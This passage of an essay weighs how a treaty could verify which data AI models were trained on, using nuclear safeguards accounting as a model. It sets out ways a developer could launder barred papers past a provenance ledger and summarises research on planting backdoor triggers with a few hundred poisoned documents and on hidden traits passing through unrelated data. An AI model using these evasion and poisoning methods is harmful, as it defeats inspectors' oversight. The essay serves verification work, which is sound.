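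Daley therefore wants monitoring during training, a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties that increase in stages. But closer monitoring also reveals more secrets. In the agreement Daley considers, the United States and China would declare training runs above a certain amount of computation, and even records of chip use could reveal how a laboratory works. Each side would restrict access for fear of spying, the other would demand more access because it was still uncertain, and those demands would increase the fear. A rule on data would probably make this worse. Inspectors can check the amount of computation without reading the training text, but to find a barred paper, they or a machine they trust must examine that text.

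## Whether derived data can be traced to its source

An inspector who is allowed to read every training text could still miss a barred paper if someone has rewritten it. Nuclear inspectors also deal with material that changes form. A reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium, a fuel plant blends uranium of different grades, and an operator may split one batch into five. Their accounts can follow these changes because physical laws determine what can turn into what, and roughly how much. No such laws govern derived data, which people or models make from other data by paraphrase, translation, summary or generation.

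### How nuclear accounts follow a change

The IAEA has a separate reporting code for each kind of change.

| Change | Code | What keeps the entry honest |
|---|---|---|
| Rebatching: the operator splits, merges or renames batches | RM and RP | The amounts taken from old batches must equal the amounts added to new ones |
| Category change: for example, natural uranium becomes part of an enriched blend | NE and five similar codes | One account falls and the other rises by the same amount |
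| Nuclear loss: uranium burns up, or plutonium decays | LN | Reactor records or known decay rates |
| Nuclear production: uranium turns into plutonium | NP | Reactor records |

The US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory gives the example of a plant that blends 10 kg of natural uranium with enriched uranium. The natural account falls by 10 kg and the enriched account rises by 10,000 grams.

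When a fuel assembly arrives, the operator enters the manufacturer's weights. After the assembly has spent time in the reactor, the operator has to calculate how much uranium it has lost and how much plutonium it has gained, using the power logs and the record of where the assembly sat. Under the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook*, the national authority approves the method of calculation.

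Inspectors can check the result against the heat the reactor produced. As a rule of thumb, a reactor fuelled with natural uranium makes a little under a gram of plutonium for each megawatt-day of heat. A reactor running at 10 megawatts for 300 days a year would make just under 3 kg a year, so it would take about three years to make a significant quantity. According to an older IAEA article, the vast majority of research reactors under safeguards ran at 10 megawatts or less.

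Reactor physics is useful even to people who can't enter the facility. Open Nuclear Network's *Modeling Plutonium Production in the Experimental Light Water Reactor of North Korea* combined a model of the reactor's core with satellite images and found that the reactor could make up to 20 kg of weapons-grade plutonium a year if its operators changed the fuel very quickly. Because the observed shutdowns lasted several weeks, the more realistic maximum was 15 kg.

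Reactors also make neptunium, and americium forms both in the fuel and later as plutonium decays. A state might be able to use either in a bomb, but the agency's statute doesn't class them as nuclear material, so the agency monitors them under a separate scheme instead of the ordinary material balance. At plants that could separate them from used fuel, inspectors carry out flowsheet verification, confirming directly that the plant runs the process it declared. This is probably the nearest nuclear model for derived data, since it checks how a product was made without relying on a balance.

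### One paper, four steps

Rewriting a paper doesn't preserve a fixed share of its content. A 300-token summary of a 10,000-token virology paper might keep its one dangerous finding, while a 9,000-token paraphrase might lose it. A model can also write a hundred versions without using up any of the original, so the accounts would show a gain with no matching loss. Each version has a new hash that can't be traced back to the source, so the developer has to declare the source.

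Suppose a developer wants to benefit from a barred paper without training its main model on the text. It has a language model summarize the paper, turns the summary into questions, trains a second model on the questions, and has that model write answers for the main model to learn from. AI researchers call the model that writes the answers the teacher and the one that learns from them the student.

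| Step | What an honest ledger shows | What an inspector could learn from the product alone |
|---|---|---|
| A 500-token summary | A new hash, with the paper as its source | Findings in new words, which a virologist might recognise |
| Forty questions with answers | New hashes, with the summary as their source | Separate facts, some of which may also be in textbooks |
| A teacher trained on the questions | The hash of its weights, with the questions among its sources | Possibly that it answers virology questions well |
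| 50,000 answers to general questions | 50,000 new hashes, with the teacher as their source | Perhaps nothing about virology |

If every link is recorded, an inspector can trace the answers back to the paper. A dishonest developer can prevent this by omitting a single link. For example, it could record the summary as a note written by its own staff. Every later record could then be true, but the trail would end at an innocent-looking file. The ledger would still balance, and replaying the student's training would correctly confirm that the 50,000 answers produced its weights.

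Translations and close paraphrases are easier to recognise. An inspector could machine-translate foreign-language files back into English and look for close matches with the 2,000 papers. A close paraphrase keeps the order of the argument and most of the numbers, so software has a fair chance of finding it too. Software is less likely to find a summary, and unlikely to find a single question based on one of the papers.

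Inspectors can at least check an origin that the developer has declared. If the ledger records that a model wrote a text from a particular prompt and random seed, they can run the model again and compare its output with the text. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* includes checks of this kind under the first of the four claims it proposes that inspectors verify. But the prompt needs a record of origin as well, because a developer could put the barred summary in the prompt, ask a permitted model to repeat it, and truthfully declare that the model wrote the text.

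### What can pass through unrelated text

The last row of the table matters mainly if answers that never mention virology can still teach it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, which suggests that they might. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it continue sequences of random numbers. After removing anything that referred to the trait, they trained a student model on the rest, and the student also came to prefer owls.

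In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment with three smaller models. Each student trained on 10,000 number sequences from a teacher with a stated preference, and a control student trained on sequences from an ordinary model. In the most extreme case they describe, the student named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control.

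An inspector could have learned little about the source from reading the numbers. A simple classifier trained to tell a panda-loving teacher's sequences from ordinary ones scored an AUC of 0.53, barely better than guessing. The effect was weaker when the teacher wrote chess moves instead of numbers, and one of the three models, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect.

Learning a favourite animal is very different from learning the contents of a scientific paper. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) ran a closer test, of whether a student model could learn something it had no other way of knowing. They created a small random neural network that turns four numbers into four others, and trained a teacher model on 50,000 examples of this mapping. The teacher then wrote 250,000 lists of words and 10,000 answers to everyday instructions, from which the researchers filtered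 out digits and any words connected with the task.

The student learned part of the rule. Its predictions accounted for 38% of the variation in the correct outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for the best linear formula. But this happened only when it was trained on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each point. A student trained on the words alone learned to reply with four numbers, but its predictions accounted for none of the variation.

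An existing skill did pass through words alone. The researchers trained a teacher to count letters and had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions. Training on those answers raised a student's counting accuracy from 27.3% to 44.1%, while training on the unmodified model's answers resulted in 26.6%. When the researchers trained only some of the layers in both models, the student reached 59.8%. They also steered a teacher into cheating at computer chess and trained students on its number sequences. Those students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

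This is limited evidence about the virology rule, because none of these tests tried to pass on the facts in a particular document. The closest test used an arbitrary number rule, which did not pass to the student without the teacher's probabilities, and the developer of a rival model often can't obtain those. The teacher and student also started from the same base model. Dubiński and colleagues note that the love of owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

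Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, raise a more basic doubt. In their experiments the effect depended on LoRA fine-tuning and on the size of the add-on that LoRA trains. It disappeared when they trained all the weights, as developers do in pretraining. The effect also depended on context. After training, a student that normally named wolves in 8.9% of its answers did so in 50.4% when the test began with the same standing instructions as the training, but in only 12.9% without them. *Beyond Owls*, published four months later, reports more impressive transfer, but its students also trained with LoRA, so it doesn't answer the objection.

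Later studies have found the effect in more settings but have not settled how widely it occurs. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that animal preferences passed through all eight new kinds of task tested. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) found that a preference the student picked up from numbers also changed the pictures made by an image generator that used the student to interpret text. However, *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that training only the first language layer, which had been enough in text-only models, did not reproduce the effect in a model that also takes images.

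Inspectors may have alternatives to reading the data. Amjith and colleagues describe a method that identified the hidden trait in nearly every case by examining a single student's weights. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* describes one that finds and blocks the transfer without harming the student's performance on its task. Nobody has yet shown that such methods extend from simple preferences to knowledge of a subject. If they did, they would give an inspector evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's account of where the data came from.

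A corpus written entirely by humans may still carry a model's influence. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), researchers have also passed on hidden traits by selecting data. A ledger would therefore have to list the models that chose the documents as well as those that wrote them. Screening the data would not fully solve the problem, since Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

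### Learning from a rival's model

Companies also train on the output of other companies' models, a practice known as distillation, sometimes without permission. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

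Such a developer may be unable to fill in the ledger truthfully even if it wants to, because it knows that a rival's model wrote the answers but not what the rival trained that model on. An inspector can trace the data further only if the rival also keeps a ledger and lets the inspector see it.

The company that owns the teacher does have a useful record of what it sent out. If it hashed every answer, at a hundred million answers a day and 32 bytes a hash, it would need to store 3.2 gigabytes a day, or a little over a terabyte a year. An inspector could compare the hashes with those in the student's corpus. This would catch a careless developer, but a careful one would evade it by changing a word in each answer. If a developer downloaded an open-weight teacher and ran it on its own chips, the teacher's owner would have no record of the answers.

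### Data that training itself creates

A developer that uses reinforcement learning can't commit to its data before training, because the model generates the data during training. The model attempts a task, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

The developer could commit to the procedure instead. It would lodge hashes of the starting weights, the tasks, the scoring program and the random seeds before the run, then hash each batch of attempts before using it. Similarly, at a reactor, the authority approves the method for calculating plutonium in advance, and the operator records the amount afterwards. An inspector could load a checkpoint, regenerate some of the attempts and score them again.

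Exact regeneration is difficult for the same reason as exact replay, but the consequences can be larger. If a rounding difference changes one word early in a long attempt, everything the model writes after it may differ too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats controlling this variation as a separate problem. Until someone solves it at full scale, an inspector would have trouble telling a mismatch caused by this variation from an invented attempt.

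Barred material can also reach the model through the scoring program, where a search of the training text would miss it. Suppose the program contains the answers to the forty virology questions. The model never reads the paper or the answers, but it guesses and is marked repeatedly until it writes the right answer. Because the model wrote all the text it trained on, the ledger would have to cover the scoring program and whatever its makers used to build it. If the model can search the web while it practises, it may find the barred paper itself, and the developer would have to log every page it retrieved.

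### Registering teachers

An honest developer can easily keep a lineage record, which lists the sources of each derived file and the model and prompt that produced it. The record would help find mistakes, such as one team unknowingly using another team's summary of a barred paper. But a dishonest developer could leave entries out of it, as they could with the rest of the ledger.

Registering teacher models would help more. There are far fewer teachers than files, and one entry could hold a teacher's hash, its base model and its own training record. Every document in a corpus might then need either a receipt from an outside supplier or a registered teacher with a recorded prompt. A developer that used an unregistered teacher would have to give a false origin instead of leaving it blank. If it falsely named a registered teacher, inspectors would probably detect this by rerunning a sample of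 the recorded prompts.

The base model is worth recording because the evidence so far suggests that hidden traits pass mainly between models that share one. Any use of the teacher's probabilities is also worth recording, because they mattered so much in the number experiment. An inspector with limited time could start with the students that shared a base model with their teacher and used its probabilities.

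The developer could still get round the rule in two ways. Its staff could write the summary by hand, or an accomplice could post it on a website for the developer to download with a genuine receipt. Both take more people and planning than deleting a line from a ledger, and that extra activity gives whistleblowers something to report, but neither takes much computing.

### Where inheritance would have to stop

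A stricter remedy would pass a source's status on to everything made from it, so that a summary of a barred paper was barred too. Some countries apply a similar rule to uranium, supplying it only under an agreement that requires the buyer to track the material and report on it to them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also covers equipment. A member may not supply a non-nuclear-weapon state with equipment specially designed to make plutonium, even for peaceful purposes, unless the nuclear material involved is under safeguards. By analogy, a teacher model trained on barred papers would pass its barred status on to every answer it wrote.

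Taken literally, such a rule would soon cover almost everything. If one web page in a thousand came from a model with barred status, the chance that a corpus of just 10,000 pages contained none of them would be

0.999<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 0.00005

or about one in 22,000. A real corpus has billions of pages. Nearly every new model would inherit the status and pass it on through whatever it wrote, and the label would no longer tell an inspector anything.

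The rule could stop applying after a fixed number of steps, but a developer can always get around that limit by adding another rewrite. It could stop applying when the barred share of a dataset is small enough, but someone would have to decide how small a share is harmless. Or it could follow the practice of the IAEA, which can end safeguards on nuclear material that is no longer usable or that cannot practicably be recovered. Even then, a state with an Additional Protocol must report where it keeps certain waste containing plutonium and give 180 days' notice before processing it further.

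The equivalent test for text would be whether someone could recover the paper's findings from the derived file. This seems the most workable of the three. An expert could apply it to a summary or a question by reading it, and the 50,000 general answers would usually pass. Reading would not be enough for number sequences, so an inspector would have to train a student model on them and see what it learned.

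But a test of what the file contains could also flag permitted text. A permitted textbook may state the same finding as the barred paper in almost the same words, and a model would learn the same thing from either. If the treaty's purpose is to control the use of 2,000 particular papers, the textbook is allowed and the inspector needs to know where each sentence came from. If its purpose is to keep the findings out of models, the textbook must be barred too, and the inspector doesn't need to know which source a sentence came from.

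## How small a quantity of data matters

Nuclear inspectors can ignore very small amounts of plutonium because a bomb needs kilograms. A state may ask the IAEA to exempt plutonium that it uses in gram quantities as the sensing part of an instrument. A thief would have to take apart thousands of those instruments to collect one significant quantity.

Nobody has a comparable figure for training data. Experiments since 2025 suggest amounts from about 100,000 tokens to more than 300 million, but they tested different kinds of learning and measured it in different ways.

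### Planting a trigger

One of the smallest figures comes from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in a corpus to give the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each planted document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred tokens of gibberish. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the training data and tested whether the trigger made the finished model write gibberish.

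The attack needed more than 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed a fixed percentage of the corpus. At 0.1%, for example, that would have been 260 million tokens for the largest model.

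The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests when they contained a trigger, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples were needed.

The threshold for making a model write gibberish, a very simple behaviour, is somewhere between 100 and 250 documents. Souly and colleagues leave open whether complicated behaviours need more data, and whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a trigger that made a model switch from English to German.

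At 10,000 tokens a paper, 420,000 tokens is the length of 42 of the 2,000 virology papers. That doesn't mean 42 papers would teach a model virology, because the 250 planted documents all repeat the same association, whereas a scientific paper contains many separate facts and may state some of them only once.

### Teaching a body of facts

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested how often a fact has to appear in the training data for a model to learn it. They mixed invented biographies with ordinary web text. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject and employer. Since the people didn't exist, a model could learn about them only from the biographies.

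The models learned almost nothing from the biographies until these reached a critical share of the training mixture. A 410-million-parameter model trained on 1.28 million biographies recalled almost none of the facts when the biographies made up 30% of the data, and about 80% of them when they made up 40%. Longer training barely helped below the threshold. At a share of 20%, a 70-million-parameter model saw each biography about 3,000 times and still learned almost nothing from them. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capacity, which training allocates to whatever reduces the overall loss most. On their account, learning a fact that appears too rarely reduces the loss less than using the same capacity for web text.

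This threshold is more like a significant quantity than the 250 documents are, but it varies with model size. The frequency at which a model starts to learn a fact fell by a factor of about 14 for every tenfold increase in size. If that trend continued from 410 million parameters to 200 billion, which is far beyond the range of the experiment, the threshold would fall about 1,250-fold. A treaty that set a harmless amount of data for one generation of models would probably have to lower it for the next.

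The number of tokens is also a poor measure of how much a model can learn from a dataset. In a test with real biographies from Wikipedia, Gu and colleagues added short restatements that gave only a person's name, birth date and occupation. They kept the biographies' total share of the training data at 10%. When the restatements came to 30% of the length of the original biographies, the model learned 20 times as many facts. In another test, removing half of the biographies and repeating the rest more often quadrupled the number of facts it learned.

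A developer could do the same with the virology papers by reducing them to a list of findings and repeating the list. It could also make the papers the whole training mixture at the end of the run. The threshold is therefore some reassurance about a few papers that slipped past a filter, but much less about papers that a developer used on purpose.

### Taking a subject out and putting it back

Another way to look for a threshold is to remove a subject from the training data and see how much further training is needed to restore it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. Their strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two key terms from a list, which a language model had drawn up from about 24,000 documents on the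 subject. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training.

On one form of test, the filtered models did no better than chance at questions about the subject, and their other abilities were not noticeably worse. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on text about the missing subject for 10,000 steps, using 305 million tokens. They report that the filtered models substantially resisted this training, withstanding more than ten times as much of it as models with safeguards added after pretraining. However, a filtered model could still use the information if the prompt contained it.

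Taken alone, that result suggests that 20 million tokens of virology would do little for a model that had never seen the subject. In other experiments, models recovered much faster. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia without its biology articles. After 85 million tokens of biology, it predicted biology text as well as a model that had trained on everything. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed medical documents from the training data of a 1-billion-parameter model. The model needed only about 100,000 tokens from medical papers to predict such papers as well as the unfiltered model.

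That is the length of ten papers, and about 1/3,000 of the amount that the models in O'Brien and colleagues' study resisted. The studies used different measures, which probably explains much of the difference. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical papers, which can improve as the model picks up their style and vocabulary, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had also learned from educational web pages, so its predictions of research papers may have been fairly easy to match. Still, an inspector relying on these studies could put the amount of data that matters anywhere from ten papers to more than 30,000.

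Glarou and Jaggi also tested a stronger safeguard. Every 50 steps, they updated the model to make its predictions of the removed medical text worse. The model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, 20 times as many as after filtering alone, but this is still only about a tenth of the length of the virology list. The method would also be awkward under the virology rule, because the developer has to feed the barred text to the model to suppress it. The ledger would need a separate entry for this use, and inspectors would have to check that the updates were suppressing the text.

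### What a filter leaves behind

A filter never catches everything, so it matters how much a model learns from the data that gets through. In a small experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on English and Spanish stories after filtering out the Spanish ones. They found that the model's Spanish improved quickly when the filter missed even a few of them.

Some of the remainder is inside documents about other subjects. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compared removing whole medical documents with removing individual medical tokens from any document. With whole documents removed, the largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computation. With individual tokens removed, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth. Much of the difference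 presumably came from medical passages in documents about something else. The paper also notes that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from phrases in English documents, which an accurate ledger would have listed as English.

Removing all identifiable data may not remove the ability either. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator on collections with different shares of unsafe pictures, such as violent or sexual ones. They then gave it 10,000 prompts, nine-tenths of them designed to draw out unsafe images. When 9.6% of the training pictures were unsafe, 26.4% of the generated images were too. With no unsafe pictures in the training data, 16.6% of the generated images were still unsafe. That share fell only to 13.6% when they also removed every picture that any of four classifiers had flagged.

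In that experiment, unlike the one with triggers, the share mattered more than the count. With the same 96,000 unsafe pictures, 26.2% of results were unsafe when the collection held one million pictures and 20.6% when it held eight million.

### When dilution makes things worse

The IAEA can end safeguards on nuclear material that has been thoroughly diluted. This is safe because mixing plutonium with something inert makes it harder to recover and never makes it more potent. A similar exemption for training data would be risky because dilution did not change the effect of the 250 planted documents and can even strengthen the effect of others.

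Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, built on the experiments on subliminal learning. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second model trained on those lists never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the second model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

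The extra data worked by providing a contrast. In the first 5,000 examples, the name Michael and the task of continuing a list always appear together, so training can link German to either of them. It mostly links German to the task, which has no effect on ordinary conversation. The clean lists show the same task without any German influence, which leaves the name as the explanation. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple formula for the fraction of the trait that the second model picks up:

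L = 1 ÷ ( 1 + c/p + c/(a + q·m) )

Here p is the number of poisoned examples and m the number of clean ones. The clean examples' resemblance to the poisoned ones, q, runs from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name. With the illustrative values that Clarke and colleagues use, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give

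L = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.3 + 30) ≈ 3%

and adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples gives

L = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.3 + 0.015) ≈ 76%

which is close to what happened in the experiment. If the added data is unrelated, q is 0 and L stays at 3%.

The effect also occurs without hidden signals in numbers. After training on 600 requests from a user named Michael, each answered with an obsolete bird name from an 1838 book, the same model wrote like someone from the 19th century in 8.1% of its answers to him. Adding 20,000 similar exchanges in which other users were given modern bird names raised that to 71.9%.

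The German experiment needed about 500 poisoned examples regardless of how much clean data surrounded them, and it failed when the researchers removed the names. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned only small language models and did not test pretraining, so nobody knows whether a corpus of trillions of tokens could produce the effect by accident. A developer could still produce it deliberately, and an inspector who tested the 5,000 lists separately would have passed them as harmless.

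Under nuclear rules, if a state wants to process exempted material or store it with safeguarded material, safeguards apply to it again. Inspectors could similarly reassess a dataset whenever a developer added it to a new mixture. A ledger would show them what else was in the mixture, but they might have to train a model on it to find out what the model would learn.

### How much of a corpus to check

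Inspectors don't measure every drum in a plutonium store. For a group of N similar items, the IAEA's basic formula for the number to check is

n = N × ( 1 − β<sup>1/D</sup> )

where β is the acceptable chance of missing a diversion and D is the smallest number of items that someone would have to tamper with to obtain the amount of concern. Suppose a store holds 1,000 drums with 2 kg of plutonium in each. A thief would have to empty four of them to get 8 kg, so D is 4. For a 95% chance of finding at least one empty drum, inspectors have to check 528. If the thief took only a tenth of the contents of each drum, the theft would involve 40 drums, and checking 73 would be enough, but the inspectors would have to measure those much more precisely.

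The same arithmetic works for documents. If a corpus contains 250 prohibited documents and an inspector checks a random 1% of it, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.99<sup>250</sup> ≈ 92%

With a sample of 0.1%, the chance is only about 22%. The next table gives the sample size needed for a 95% chance in a corpus of ten billion documents.

| Prohibited documents in the corpus | Share to check | Documents to check |
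|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 15 million |
| 250 | 1.2% | 119 million |
| 10 | 26% | 2.6 billion |
| 1 | 95% | 9.5 billion |

The significant quantity determines D for plutonium, but someone would have to choose D for data, and the experiments support very different choices. A sample of about 1% is enough if the concern is a trigger like the one Souly and colleagues planted, but inspectors have to check a quarter of the corpus if ten papers are enough to matter.

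These figures also assume that the inspector recognises a prohibited document on sight. An inspector who recognises only one in ten has a 22% chance of success with a 1% sample, the same as a perfect inspector with a 0.1% sample. Software can find undisguised copies, so sampling is for the documents that need an expert's judgement, such as summaries and rewritten findings. An expert reading one document a minute would need about 1,000 working years to read 119 million.

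A keyword filter would shorten the list, but not enough. If it flagged 8.4% of documents, as the strict filter of O'Brien and colleagues did, a sample of 100 million would leave more than eight million to read, including two or three of the 250. The classifier they used on some of the flagged documents would shorten the list further, but Shilov and colleagues report that when it is set to catch 98% of the relevant text, only 44% of what it flags is relevant.

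Replaying random segments of the training run would be a much weaker check. If the developer put all 250 documents in one of 1,000 segments, an inspector who replayed ten would have a 1% chance of replaying that one.

### Too little computation to notice

Compute accounting can't make up for a small sample, because even the largest amounts of data in these experiments take very little computing. Training the 200-billion-parameter model from the earlier example on 300 million tokens would take

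6 × (2 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (3 × 10<sup>8</sup>) = 3.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations

or 0.0015% of the 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> in the declared run. The cluster of 10,000 chips could do it in 90 seconds. An unexplained gap of 1% in the compute balance is nearly 700 times as large. Since the filtered models resisted 300 million tokens, a developer might well need more, but even ten times as much would come to only 0.015% of the run.

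### Rules that a ledger could support

A ledger is best suited to a ban on a large, named collection. Suppose a treaty barred a database of ten million laboratory records. Inspectors would have the exact text to search for, and a developer who wanted most of the database's value would probably have to use many of the records. Disguising them all would take a lot of work, and inspectors would have many chances to find one by sampling. The treaty could set a threshold, such as 1% of the records, from which inspectors could calculate how much to check. The parties would be choosing that threshold politically, not deriving it from how AI works, so they would need to review it as models improved.

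Inspectors could not use a ledger to verify a ban on every trace of a subject. They would have no list of texts to search for, and some of the relevant text is scattered through documents about other things. D is effectively 1, so they would have to check nearly everything and recognise all the relevant text. The parties could instead agree on a particular filter and require developers to use it. The ledger would record the filter's settings and what it removed, and inspectors could rerun it on the original files to confirm the result. This would add little computation, since O'Brien and colleagues' filtering took less than 1% of the computation used in training. But it would show only that the developer had applied the filter, not that the model had learned nothing about the subject.

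The virology rule falls between these two. It lists 2,000 specific papers, so a ledger could show that the declared corpus contained no plain copies of them, but not that it was free of ten papers' worth of rewritten findings. Experiments so far haven't shown whether that much would matter.
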